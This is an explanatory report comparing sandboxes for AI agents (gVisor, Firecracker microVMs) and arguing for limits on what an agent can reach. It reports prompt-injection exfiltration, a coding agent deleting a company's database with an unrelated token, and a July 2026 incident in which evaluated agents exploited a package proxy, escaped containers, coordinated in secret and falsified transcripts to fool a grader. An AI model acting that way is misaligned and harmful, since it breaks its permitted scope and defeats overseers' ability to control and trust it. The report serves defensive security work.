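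Network policy controls which machines and services a container may contact. gVisor's developers recommend applying it at the container level, outside the sandbox, so that code inside cannot alter it. In their security model, they also write that a sandbox "is not a substitute for a secure architecture" and warn that an attacker may not need to defeat it if a vulnerable service on the host is reachable over the network.

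### Limited protection for GPUs

Some agents need a graphics processor (GPU), for instance to train a model or test machine-learning code. gVisor normally handles a program's requests itself, but GPU support is a partial exception. A program controls a GPU by sending device-specific requests to the manufacturer's driver, which runs in the host kernel. To answer those requests without the driver, the Sentry would have to imitate it.

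gVisor forwards the requests instead. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes a component called nvproxy, which works in the sandbox and accepts requests meant for NVIDIA's driver. It copies the details of each supported request into the Sentry's memory, and the Sentry then sends the request to the real driver. nvproxy translates memory addresses and file handles where necessary but changes little else. This makes it fast, but it also means that a program in the sandbox can exploit a bug in any driver function that nvproxy supports.

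Several limits reduce the danger. The developers ran many GPU programs to see which requests they needed and chose the supported requests accordingly. The Sentry's seccomp filter blocks the rest. By default, nvproxy allows computing and basic management functions but not graphics or video, which would expose more of the driver. Protection for the rest of the host kernel is unchanged. GPU support is off unless an operator turns it on, so the agent in the invented case, which needs no GPU, would not be exposed to these risks.

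Operators who use GPUs have to keep NVIDIA's driver up to date, and gVisor can make that harder. gVisor's nvproxy has to support the exact format of each driver version's requests, which NVIDIA may change from one release to the next. An operator may therefore have to update gVisor before installing a new driver. A setting makes gVisor accept an unrecognized driver version, but the developers do not support its use.

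gVisor also does nothing extra to separate two programs that share a GPU. It does not check the memory areas that the GPU reads and writes directly. The original design proposal, gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), explicitly excluded any isolation between GPU programs beyond what the driver and hardware provide. Google Cloud accordingly tells customers not to let sandboxed pods take turns on one GPU. It cannot offer them its microVMs as an alternative, since those do not support GPUs at all.

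### Flaws in products that use gVisor

A company that sells gVisor sandboxes adds other software around them, and that software has bugs of its own. gVisor's developers ask researchers to check, before reporting a problem, whether it affects gVisor in general or only one product. Their example is GKE's Autopilot mode, in which Google restricts what customers may put in a pod's configuration. A way around those restrictions might be a vulnerability in GKE even if gVisor did exactly what the configuration required.

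*Escaping GKE gVisor sandboxing using metadata*, an undated account by a GKE user, describes a flaw of this kind. Cloud machines can query an internal metadata service for information about themselves, some of it sensitive. GKE blocked sandboxed pods from using this service, but when the user turned on GKE's network policy feature to isolate the pods further, the block stopped working. An attacker could have obtained confidential details of the machine, the project and the cluster. Google fixed the problem soon after the user reported it. Despite the title, nobody broke through gVisor itself or ran code on the host. The fault was in how Google had combined two GKE features.

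Software that runs before gVisor starts can put the host at risk. GKE uses the program containerd to prepare and launch containers. On 18 June 2026, Google Cloud's *GKE* security bulletins announced five flaws in containerd that could, among other things, let someone with permission to create pods run a command on the host. containerd processes the relevant settings before it launches the sandbox, so Google warned that GKE Sandbox with gVisor did not protect against this. An agent without that permission could not have done this. By contrast, containers in GKE Sandbox were unaffected by the Linux kernel flaws that Google had described in three bulletins in May.

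Storage drivers, which connect containers to disks, are a similar weak point because they run outside the sandbox, sometimes with extensive privileges on the host. Google Cloud warns that an attacker who exploits one could take over the whole machine, and recommends running the drivers with as few permissions as possible.

gVisor's public security record covers 109 serious flaws, most of them in the Linux kernel, and lists 105 as defended. Of the four exceptions, one was a processor side channel and two involved GPUs. The fourth was in how runc handled file paths when setting up a container, which gVisor did in a similar way. The developers selected the flaws, mainly from Google's GKE bulletins, and the record does not include the five containerd flaws from June. The record is strong evidence that gVisor blocks attacks on the Linux kernel, but the 96% success rate does not apply to the software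 around the sandbox.

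## The case for a separate kernel in a virtual machine

gVisor keeps an agent's code away from the host kernel by imitating Linux in an ordinary process. A virtual machine gives the code a real Linux kernel of its own, called the guest kernel. An agent that exploits a flaw in the guest kernel gains control of the virtual machine, but it still has to break out of it to reach the host. Copy Fail is an example. According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, it affected ordinary containers directly but affected microVMs only through their guest kernels.

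This design leaves less host code for the agent to attack, because the host has to give a microVM only a processor, some memory and a few simple devices, such as a disk and a network card.

### How the processor enforces the boundary

In *From fork() to Fleet*, a talk on OpenAI's infrastructure for agents, Bhardwaj (2026) explains how this works on Intel processors. Ordinary programs run with few privileges in ring 3, and the kernel runs with full privileges in ring 0. Virtualization adds a separate guest mode with its own rings, so a guest kernel in ring 0 has complete control of the guest but none of the host.

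When the guest needs something from outside, such as data from its disk, the processor leaves guest mode and the host takes over. This switch is called an exit. Two pieces of software on the host deal with it:

- KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that manages the processor's virtualization features.
- The virtual machine monitor, a process that sets up the guest's memory, kernel and disk, and imitates its devices.

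An attacker in the guest usually needs a bug in one of these to escape.

QEMU was the usual monitor on Linux for many years. It supports many kinds of processors and devices, most of which an agent never needs, and it is written in C. Bhardwaj says many past escapes went through its device code. A microVM uses a much smaller monitor that starts faster and emulates fewer devices. "Micro" refers to the monitor; the guest can still run a complete Linux system.

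### Firecracker and Kata Containers

Firecracker is a monitor that Amazon built for Lambda, its service for running customers' code on demand. Its developers started from crosvm, a monitor that Google wrote to run Linux on Chromebooks. Both are written in Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors common in C. Firecracker leaves out most of the hardware that QEMU can imitate. According to the project's own figures, cited in Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*, a Firecracker microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory. One host can start up to 150 of them a second.

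Firecracker also restricts its own monitor. A seccomp filter limits the monitor to 55 system calls, compared with 84 for gVisor's Sentry, and a companion program called the jailer starts it with few privileges. An attacker who takes over the monitor is therefore still confined, much like one who takes over the Sentry. Amazon uses Firecracker for its Fargate container service as well as Lambda, and Prasakis lists E2B and Vercel Sandbox among the hosted agent sandboxes that use microVMs.

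Firecracker starts virtual machines, but many operators manage their software as containers. Kata Containers, an open-source project, lets them run those containers inside virtual machines. To create a Kubernetes pod, Kata starts a virtual machine, and a small program in the guest creates the pod's containers there. The containers in a pod share a guest kernel, as they would share a Sentry under gVisor. Kata can work with several monitors, including Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and QEMU, so its protection depends partly on which one the operator chooses.

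### Reading the same file in a microVM

Return to the invented agent, whose test run has to read a source file. In gVisor, the Sentry and the Gofer fetched the file from the host. In a microVM, the operator can put the repository on a disk image, a file on the host that the guest treats as a disk. The read then works like this:

1. The test program makes a system call to open the file. The guest kernel handles the call and finds the file with its own file system code.
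2. The program makes another call to read the contents. If the guest kernel already has them in memory, it returns them without involving the host.
3. If not, the guest kernel requests certain numbered blocks from its virtual disk. This causes an exit. The monitor reads the blocks from the disk image with its own host system call and places them in the guest's memory.
4. The guest resumes, and its kernel copies the contents to the test program.

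As with gVisor, the test program never makes the request to the host kernel directly. With a microVM, the host only has to find numbered blocks in one large file. The guest handles all the folders, names and permissions, and a bug there does less damage.

A guest kernel keeps its own copy of the data it reads, which speeds up later reads but may duplicate what the host already holds in memory. The Sentry more often relies on the host's copy, which saves memory but can be slower.

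Disk images are awkward for coding agents because someone has to copy the repository in and the changes out. Sharing a folder from the host avoids this, but Bhardwaj considers shared folders very inefficient because file operations keep causing exits. Shared folders also require host software to answer the guest's file requests, which gives an attacker another target.

### Why an OpenAI engineer prefers microVMs

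Bhardwaj, who works on the systems in which OpenAI trains its agents and runs their code, gave the talk on 1 July 2026. Bhardwaj expects attacks even from agents that mean no harm, because an overzealous one might try to become root just to finish its task. The sandbox should therefore protect the host even after the agent has taken over the guest's kernel.

Containers fail this test, and Bhardwaj considers system call filters a poor fit for agents whose needs nobody can predict. Bhardwaj thinks gVisor is better but still too exposed. An attacker who takes over the Sentry or the Gofer can then attack the host kernel. This takes two exploits, and Bhardwaj worries that current models can find and chain them.

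Escaping a microVM means attacking KVM and the code behind the virtual devices. Bhardwaj says this is much harder but has happened, and expects it to happen more often as models improve.

The better argument for microVMs is that they give an attacker fewer targets at the start, not that an escape takes more steps. An attacker inside Firecracker can target KVM and a handful of devices, while one inside gVisor can target the Sentry's version of 274 system calls, along with its file systems and network stack. The number of steps does not really separate the two designs. An attacker who takes over Firecracker's monitor still has to get past its filter, but a serious bug in KVM could give control of the host kernel in a single step.

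Bhardwaj also advises startups to use microVMs from the beginning for a practical reason. Teams try containers, gVisor and other lightweight sandboxes, then discover that their agents need a missing feature and want "a whole Linux box". Bhardwaj gives no measurements of this problem in the talk, and Tencent's results suggest that it is smaller than it sounds. After some fixes, gVisor passed about as many programming tests as ordinary containers did.

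MicroVMs have costs of their own:

- **Speed:** each exit is expensive, so programs that use devices heavily slow down.
- **Memory:** the host cannot simply take back memory that a guest no longer needs. It has to ask the guest to return it.
- **GPUs:** giving a guest direct access to a GPU usually reserves the whole device for one sandbox, although some hardware can be divided.

Bhardwaj accepts these drawbacks because engineers can often work around poor performance, but a company may never regain its users' trust after a breach.

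Bhardwaj knows the subject well but is not neutral. Bhardwaj's team at Google wrote crosvm, and according to the technology news site The Stack, Bhardwaj later developed Arrakis, an open-source microVM sandbox for agents. OpenAI also appears on gVisor's list of users, so it does not use only microVMs.

### gVisor's reply

gVisor's developers answer that the safety of a virtual machine depends on the host software around it. Some device emulation takes place in the host kernel itself. KVM can imitate the chip that delivers interrupts, for example, and an optional feature called vhost moves device handling into the kernel to make it faster. This code can be more complicated than a simple system call, and a bug in it is just as dangerous. The developers add that the monitor often runs without a sandbox, in which case an attacker who takes it over may have free run of the host.

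gVisor can use the same processor virtualization features as a virtual machine, through its KVM platform, so those features alone don't determine which design is safer.

Virtualization also doesn't protect against every flaw in the processor. gVisor's developers mention one that could let a program in a virtual machine read data from another virtual machine on the same core. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite an experiment in which one type of leak occurred between Firecracker microVMs but not on the same kind of hardware without virtualization.

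The reply shows that a virtual machine is not automatically safer, but some of it applies only to certain products. Firecracker's monitor, for instance, does run in a sandbox. Choosing between the designs requires evidence about particular products.

### A comparison of five products

The May tests by Andronchik and Lokhmakov are part of the most detailed comparison so far, which covers five products with their default settings on six measures. Three use microVMs (E2B on Firecracker, Arrakis on Cloud Hypervisor and microsandbox on libkrun). The others are gVisor and Daytona, which uses ordinary containers. The researchers measured attack surface and leakage directly. They used both measurements and source code to assess stacking, meaning how many extra Linux protections an operator can add. They took vulnerability history, patch speed and fuzzing from public records.

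| Measure | gVisor | E2B | Arrakis | microsandbox | Daytona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different host system calls used in the Python test | 41 | 13 | 8 | 25 | 62 |
| Kernel features reachable, out of 14 linked to past exploits | 5 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Host details leaked in 28 checks | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Protections an operator cannot add, out of 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Engine vulnerabilities published from May 2024 to May 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
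| Vulnerabilities that might allow an escape | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Age of the engine version | Current | Unchanged for 399 days | Unchanged for 471 days | Current | Current |
| Public fuzzing | Continuous | None | Tests exist but do not run | None | Limited |

The microVMs made fewer kinds of calls to the host than gVisor and leaked less information about it. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and the machine's model name, while Arrakis revealed the processor model. None of these details would let an attacker escape, but they could help identify the host. Daytona revealed much more, including the disks' serial numbers.

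With the microVMs, operators could also add any of the protections that the researchers could check. gVisor discards the settings for one of them, AppArmor, which restricts what a program may do, but it turns on four of the seven protections by default, more than any of the microVMs. The researchers mostly did not test whether the sandboxes still worked with the extra protections.

gVisor did best on the 14 kernel features, but this result is hard to interpret. Code in a microVM reaches most of these features in the guest kernel, so an exploit would normally give it control of the guest and not of the host. Arrakis is a partial exception. It lets programs in the guest start virtual machines of their own, which exposes more of KVM.

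gVisor also had the better vulnerability record, with no escapes among its three published flaws. Both of Firecracker's flaws could affect the host. One was a memory error in a virtual device, and the other let an attacker overwrite host files through the jailer. Nobody had published a complete escape using either. Firecracker had the tightest system call filter of the five products, so these flaws show that a small attack surface can still contain serious bugs. The zero for libkrun means little, because the researchers found no public fuzzing or academic study of it, and perhaps few people have looked for flaws. For scale, the Linux kernel had about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the same two years.

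Whether a sandbox was patched depended more on the product than on the engine underneath. Cloud Hypervisor's developers released fixes promptly, but Arrakis, which is built on it, stayed on a version from February 2025 and missed 12 releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. The self-hosted version of E2B had gone at least 44 days without a fix for the memory error in Firecracker, and nobody outside the company can tell which version of Firecracker its cloud service uses. gVisor users who kept up with its releases did better, because the fixes for its four most recent flaws came out between 165 and 458 days before the flaws were publicly announced.

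gVisor was clearly ahead on fuzzing, as the only one of the five engines with a continuous fuzzer whose results are public. Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzz tests, but its developers only check that they compile. One of these tests covers the component in which an outside expert found the possible escape by hand. Amazon may well fuzz Firecracker privately, but outsiders can't check.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the products overall, but they rate each one for resistance to escape, and only gVisor passed without reservations. A pass required two years without a published escape and either good fuzzing or a tight filter. gVisor would no longer meet that standard, because the Gofer flaw published in September 2026 allowed an escape.

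The researchers also did not attack any of the sandboxes. They assumed a single operator running hostile code on its own servers, and excluded hardware side channels and attacks by one customer on another. A cloud company that runs code for thousands of strangers would need to know about both.

### Tests with AI agents

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026), an August post for the security company Trail of Bits, reported that a cyber-capable model escaped a conventional virtual machine but could only lock up the host when confined by Firecracker. The conventional machine ran on QEMU, so the result fits Bhardwaj's preference for small monitors. But this was one engineer's trial, and it can't show how Firecracker would fare against a stronger model or a longer attempt.

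Systematic tests have mostly been of containers. The agent escape benchmark that Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), covers only Docker and Kubernetes and excludes escapes from virtual machines. It has 18 tasks with known weaknesses, at five levels of difficulty. At first, no model solved any task in the two hardest levels. Within about two months, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so well that the public benchmark was no longer a useful test of the strongest models.

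AgentEscapeBench, a newer agent benchmark, goes beyond containers. Its targets include Firecracker as well as Docker and parts of the Chromium web browser. A model must build a working exploit, which the benchmark runs in a fresh virtual machine to confirm the escape. The project's overview gives no scores, so it doesn't help an operator choose between Firecracker and gVisor.

### The same network access

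If the hypothetical company moved its agent from gVisor to Firecracker, the agent would have its own kernel. But it could still change the same files and use the same secrets, and the host would still forward its packets to the same three services.

Both designs strengthen the boundary with the host, but neither restricts what the code may contact. An operator has to add that control separately. In *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*, Red Hat's Geiger (2026) did this by combining a Kata microVM with a policy layer. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left network controls and secrets handling for later work. About two weeks after Bhardwaj's talk, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a package proxy they were allowed to use. According to The Stack, OpenAI's disclosures gave no sign that the sandbox design was at fault.

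## The case for limiting what an agent can reach

An agent can do serious damage without leaving its sandbox, and some people argue that operators should address that danger first. gVisor's developers acknowledge the danger when they warn that a sandbox cannot replace a secure architecture.

An operator can't simply take away an agent's access to files and services, because the agent needs them to do its work. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a microVM system for agents, notes that even a small job such as fixing a failing test requires network access, credentials and a way to return the finished work. An agent can also do harm through each of these.

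In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but it also asked the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, the model's own defences had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, either by keeping the credentials out of its reach or by blocking the outgoing connection. A user-space kernel or a guest kernel would have allowed both the file read and the connection, so neither would have kept the credentials from leaking.

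An allowlist would have stopped that attack, but harm can still come through a flaw in a permitted service, a legitimate API used to send data out, a valid credential used for the wrong purpose, or a file that someone later trusts.

### A flaw in a permitted service

A service the agent is allowed to reach runs on another machine and may have bugs. A bug might let a caller use the service's network connection, for instance, or gain administrator rights over the service. An agent that exploits such a bug can do things through the service that its sandbox would not let it do directly. OpenAI confirmed in its technical report that its agents did this to a package proxy in July 2026.

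Intercepting system calls doesn't prevent an agent from attacking the proxy, because the attack uses the same calls as downloading a package. In both cases, the agent connects to an approved address, sends data and reads the reply. Whether the data is an ordinary request or an exploit depends on how the proxy's code interprets it, and that code runs outside the sandbox.

A microVM has the same limitation. Red Hat's *Layered sandboxing for AI agents* (2026) acknowledges that the company's product based on Kata Containers does not inspect what a program sends, so stolen secrets leave the virtual machine like any other traffic. Raftari's *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) compares recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concludes that an agent can bypass a secure container through an authorised proxy.

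### A legitimate API that carries data out

Data can also leave through a service that has no flaw. Anthropic describes such a case in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, and lists it among the risks it missed. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The code can access little of the user's computer beyond a folder the user selects, and it can connect only to approved addresses. One of those is Anthropic's own API, because Cowork can't function without the model.

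An outside party reported a way to steal files from Cowork users through Anthropic's API. The attack used a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. Cowork's network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the allowlist. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated."

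The agent needed to be able to perform each step for its normal work. The system calls specified a file to read and a connection to use, but not whose account would receive the data. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the same difficulty in checks on an agent's tool calls. An agent may have permission to read a confidential document and permission to send a message, so a check that evaluates each call separately will approve both, even when the two together leak the document.

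Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as a grant of every function available at that address, whereas it used to think of the list as a set of safe destinations. It also added a proxy that inspects traffic to the API and accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token, so an attacker's key no longer works.

The security company PromptArmor had already reported what appears to be the same flaw in January 2026. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that the flaw first came to light in Claude Code in October 2025. PromptArmor said Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it, and had left it to users to keep sensitive files away from the agent.

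Anthropic reports that the standard isolation tools in its products, including gVisor, have been dependable, and that the part that failed was an allowlist proxy it built itself. This is one company's experience, and it predates the gVisor flaws of September and October 2026. Still, it gives companies with a well-tested sandbox a reason to look next at what the sandbox is allowed to contact.

Code-hosting services create a similar risk, and the company in the invented case has one on its allowlist. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's may let data out, because the network filter does not inspect the traffic. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated such a leak with test repositories by planting instructions in a bug report in a public repository. An agent that read the report copied private information into a pull request, a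 proposed code change that anyone could read. GitHub allows each of those actions, and the agent had permission to perform them.

### A valid credential used for the wrong purpose

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It searched unrelated files, found a token for Railway, the startup's cloud provider, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

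Railway later recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, writing for the company, explains that Railway's API accepted the request as it would have from any other program with a valid token. The token gave access to the customer's whole account. Railway also offered tokens for a single project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the company had not made it obvious which kind to choose. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

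There was no attacker, and Railway's API worked as designed. At the level of system calls, the agent read a file and sent a short message to a server. A user-space kernel cannot determine from those calls that the token was unrelated to the task, or that the server would respond by deleting a database. A sandbox could have helped by hiding the unrelated files, but only if the operator had decided not to share them.

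Tokens with far more access than a task requires are not unusual. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* describes a common way of connecting an AI assistant to GitHub, in which one token opens every repository the user can access, public or private. The Git token in the invented case also opens too much, giving access to 40 repositories for a job that concerns one.

### A file that someone trusts later

An agent's changes remain after its session ends, and other programs may act on them. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways around the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In four of the seven, the agent wrote a file in the project folder, where it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it. For example, a code editor may run tasks defined in a project's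 settings, and Git can run helper programs named in its settings.

These tools did not use gVisor, but it would not have blocked this kind of attack in a shared project folder. The Sentry would have carried out the write because the operator had allowed it. The harm happens later, in a different program whose system calls gVisor does not intercept. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the damage an agent can do extends to "everything the agent can write that the host later trusts".

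The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells a product for monitoring this kind of handover. Google lowered the severity rating of both Antigravity reports because it considered the attacks difficult to carry out. The developers of Cursor and Codex released fixes for the flaws in their tools.

NVIDIA's security guidance advises operators to block writes outside the project folder, partly because computers run some files automatically, such as those a terminal loads when it opens. This restriction doesn't cover files inside the folder. In the invented case, the agent's repair goes into a repository that other developers will open in their editors. The company's build machines will also run the code, perhaps with credentials the agent never had. Anything harmful in the repair could then take effect on the developers' computers or the build machines.

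### What three destinations and one token add up to

Anthropic's new view of allowlists concerns what a service can do when it works as designed. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (August 2026) applies similar reasoning to services that an agent takes over. GitLab, which makes software development tools, argues that people who write allowlists usually consider what data could leave through each entry, but should also consider what the service can contact, because an agent that takes over the service gains its connections.

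GitLab recommends treating any internal service that an untrusted program can contact as if it were exposed to the internet. The advice applies equally to automated build machines, hosted sandboxes, and AI companies' test environments.

The table applies this reasoning to the invented case, in which the allowlist has three entries.

| Permitted service | What the agent can do if the service works as designed | What the agent gains if it takes the service over |
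|---|---|---|
| Package proxy | Download packages | Everything the proxy can contact, possibly the whole internet |
| Git server | Use all 40 repositories that its token opens | Every repository on the server |
| Model API | Send data to the model provider, perhaps to someone else's account | Whatever the provider's servers can contact |

The agent can get into all 40 repositories without exploiting anything, because the token it needs for one of them also gives access to the other 39. Reaching the open internet does require a flaw in the package proxy, which has an outside connection so that it can fetch packages from public sources. Unless someone has restricted that connection, an agent that takes control of the proxy can use it to contact any site. With only one token and three approved destinations, the agent can then reach the repositories and the open internet without breaking out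 of the sandbox.

The agent can reach even more by combining these routes. At first, it can't directly use the cloud key in its home folder because the cloud provider is not on the allowlist. Once the agent has internet access through the package proxy, it can use the key to get into the company's cloud account. Raftari recommends that security reviews test such combinations, since each control may seem acceptable on its own.

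This calculation shows what an agent could reach, not how likely it is to succeed. Taking over a well-maintained package proxy is much harder than misusing a token, though OpenAI's agents did it in July using previously unknown flaws. The calculation is most useful for comparing precautions. Limiting the token to one repository would remove the other 39 from the agent's direct reach. If the proxy could contact only the package registries it serves, an agent that took it over could no longer use it to reach the whole internet. Replacing gVisor with Firecracker would not narrow the access that either the token or the proxy provides.

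*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes starting with no permissions and adding a few for each task, instead of trimming a long list. By default, an agent could not contact anyone or send any data. Each permission would specify a destination, a type of data and a purpose, and the operator could withdraw it. How narrow these permissions should be is still an open question. The Cowork case suggests that restricting only the destination is too coarse, because the agent's normal work and the theft both used Anthropic's API.

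### Why these limits need a sound kernel boundary

In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) tested how much strict limits on reach can achieve, using a macOS prototype in which the agent cannot open project files, start programs or use the network by itself. It must ask a broker, a separate program that checks each request against a policy before carrying it out. The test consisted of 74 attacks, including replays of ten public incidents.

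| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| A list of approved tools | 66 |
| The same list and a typical sandbox for commands | 56 |
| Commey's broker | 2 |

Two attacks got past the broker, and both hid a secret in traffic to a permitted service. A conventional command sandbox stopped only ten of the attacks that succeeded without it.

The figures make the broker look somewhat better than it may be in practice. It held 14 of the attacks for a person to approve or refuse, and Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. The broker also let only four of seven ordinary workflows finish. Commey, who designed both the broker and the tests, excluded attacks on the kernel, even though the prototype relies on the kernel and its sandbox to keep the agent from bypassing the broker.

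Some people argue for strengthening the kernel boundary first because many limits on an agent's reach are programs or rules on the same machine as the agent. In Claude Code, for example, a proxy outside the sandbox enforces the network limits, according to Anthropic. An agent that escapes and takes control of the host can often shut down such a proxy or change the machine's network rules. If the host also runs a credential proxy, the agent may be able to read the secrets it holds.

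OpenShell, an NVIDIA system, restricts which files an agent can use and which services it can contact. Red Hat argues that these controls all depend on a kernel that works properly. OpenShell's network proxy also shares that kernel with the agent, so an attack that corrupts kernel memory, as Copy Fail did, might alter the proxy. In a follow-up post, Red Hat extends the argument to any security tool that shares a kernel with the program it is supposed to control. Red Hat sells the virtual machine product it recommends as a remedy, but the reasoning holds for other products too.

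Cowork shows why it matters where a control runs. Anthropic says two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms work outside the guest kernel, so they would keep working even if the agent became root in the virtual machine. The other four depend on the guest. The proxy Anthropic added to stop uploads to other people's accounts also runs inside the virtual machine, so an agent with full control of the guest might be able to get around it.

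gVisor's developers make a similar case for their own sandbox, which they say should make it harder for an attacker to override the host's network policy.

Some limits would still hold even if the agent took over the host. If the Git server restricts a token to one repository, the agent cannot expand the token's access by controlling the machine it runs on. But it may be able to steal the tokens of other agents on that machine. If ten agents on one host each hold a token for a different repository, a single escape could give one of them access to all ten repositories.

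## What failed in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The July 2026 incident is the best-documented case in which agents attacked both a kernel boundary and the limits on what they could reach. Over 12 days, agents that OpenAI was evaluating got onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face and took over part of OpenAI's research systems.

Much of this account comes from OpenAI's technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also examines the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

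### The intended design

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each task gives the agent a target program and one flaw to use against it. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally keep its models from doing dangerous security work, to measure their full ability. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available with safeguards.

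According to OpenAI, each run had its own container, with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. At least some of these containers ran inside virtual machines. OpenAI set the network rules separately from the container, so that an agent could use these tools without having unrestricted network access.

The ExploitGym agents had no direct internet access. They installed software through a shared package proxy, JFrog's Artifactory, which ran inside OpenAI's research network and could fetch material from outside. Some of OpenAI's other research projects could also read web content through a central cache.

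This is much like the invented company's arrangement, but a very large number of OpenAI's agents used the same proxy, and until early July many of them also shared a credential for it.

### Messages left on the package proxy

The trouble began in training runs two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. It tried to make the package proxy fetch them. The attempt failed but accidentally left a file on the proxy. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing database file reasoned that agents in other containers might have it, and saved a note on the proxy requesting it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, using the proxy as a message board.

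The agents exchanged messages using the shared credential that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, which also let them save files. OpenAI says they did not exploit a vulnerability to do this. They could still have exchanged messages if every container had been perfectly isolated from the host kernel.

OpenAI removed the credential from new runs in early July, but on 8 July agents started a new message board by creating folders on the proxy and using the folder names as messages. Wijk and colleagues explain that this required only the permissions an agent needs to install packages. As far as they know, Artifactory is not designed to prevent communication between users.

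### A way onto the internet

By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them contact outside addresses through the package proxy. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access, but agents kept using both in June.

On the same day, agents in an unrelated project got out through the web cache, which they had permission to use. They found six publicly exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI found no connection with the July break-in. The cache was meant to give agents web content, but it also let them create things in other people's accounts.

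On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to turn their shared credential into an administrator's. Within days, they were running their own commands on the proxy. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym but saw no need to stop the evaluation. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the proxy unavailable, and responders then discovered the takeover. OpenAI took the proxy offline, built a new one, removed the shared credential and blocked the vulnerable functions. It resumed its security evaluations on 7 July.

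Less than two days after the new proxy came online, agents used a different, previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet again. OpenAI had fixed the first flaw but not what made it dangerous, which was that untrusted agents could send requests to a complicated program connected to the internet.

### Root access on 9 July

On 9 July, an agent escaped from its container and gained root access to the virtual machine around it. A second agent did the same that night and then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, so the agent reached the internet through the package proxy instead.

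The container had failed completely, but the network rules were a separate boundary and still worked, presumably because OpenAI enforced them somewhere that root in the virtual machine could not change. The agent then reached the internet by a route that did not require root access, so agents in intact containers could have used it too.

The agents do not seem to have broken out of the virtual machine itself. In one message from that day, a coordinating agent proposed that it and another agent share the work of studying the machine's virtual devices, which suggests they were looking for a way to reach the host. Neither report describes an agent reaching it. This is slight evidence in favour of microVMs, but agents with internet access had less reason to keep trying.

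Escaping from the container helped agents falsify records. The software that ran their commands was in the virtual machine, outside the container, so agents that reached the virtual machine could interfere with it and make the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. Wijk and colleagues found this general kind of tampering in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had. All the cases they found were small tests, and the agents' preparations remained visible in the transcripts.

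The agents were trying to deceive an automated grader, on the mistaken assumption that it would read the transcripts. But the same technique could mislead an operator who relies on logs to supervise agents, so the container is worth strengthening even where the network rules are sound.

Starting on 9 July, some agents also exploited another unknown flaw to replace a trusted container image in the proxy's cache with their own. Any machine that later started a container from that image would have run the agents' code. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. A stronger sandbox around the agents would not have prevented the swap, because it took place inside the proxy.

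### An application hosted on Modal

The package proxy connected agents to the internet, but according to Wijk and colleagues, it allowed only limited kinds of request, and agents sometimes could not reach Hugging Face directly from OpenAI's containers. On 9 July, agents found a more convenient base in an application that someone had built on Modal, the cloud company. The application ran tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym.

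The application ran code from anyone on the internet without requiring a password. Agents gained root access inside its container, then used the container to run scripts, relay traffic and move files during the attack on Hugging Face.

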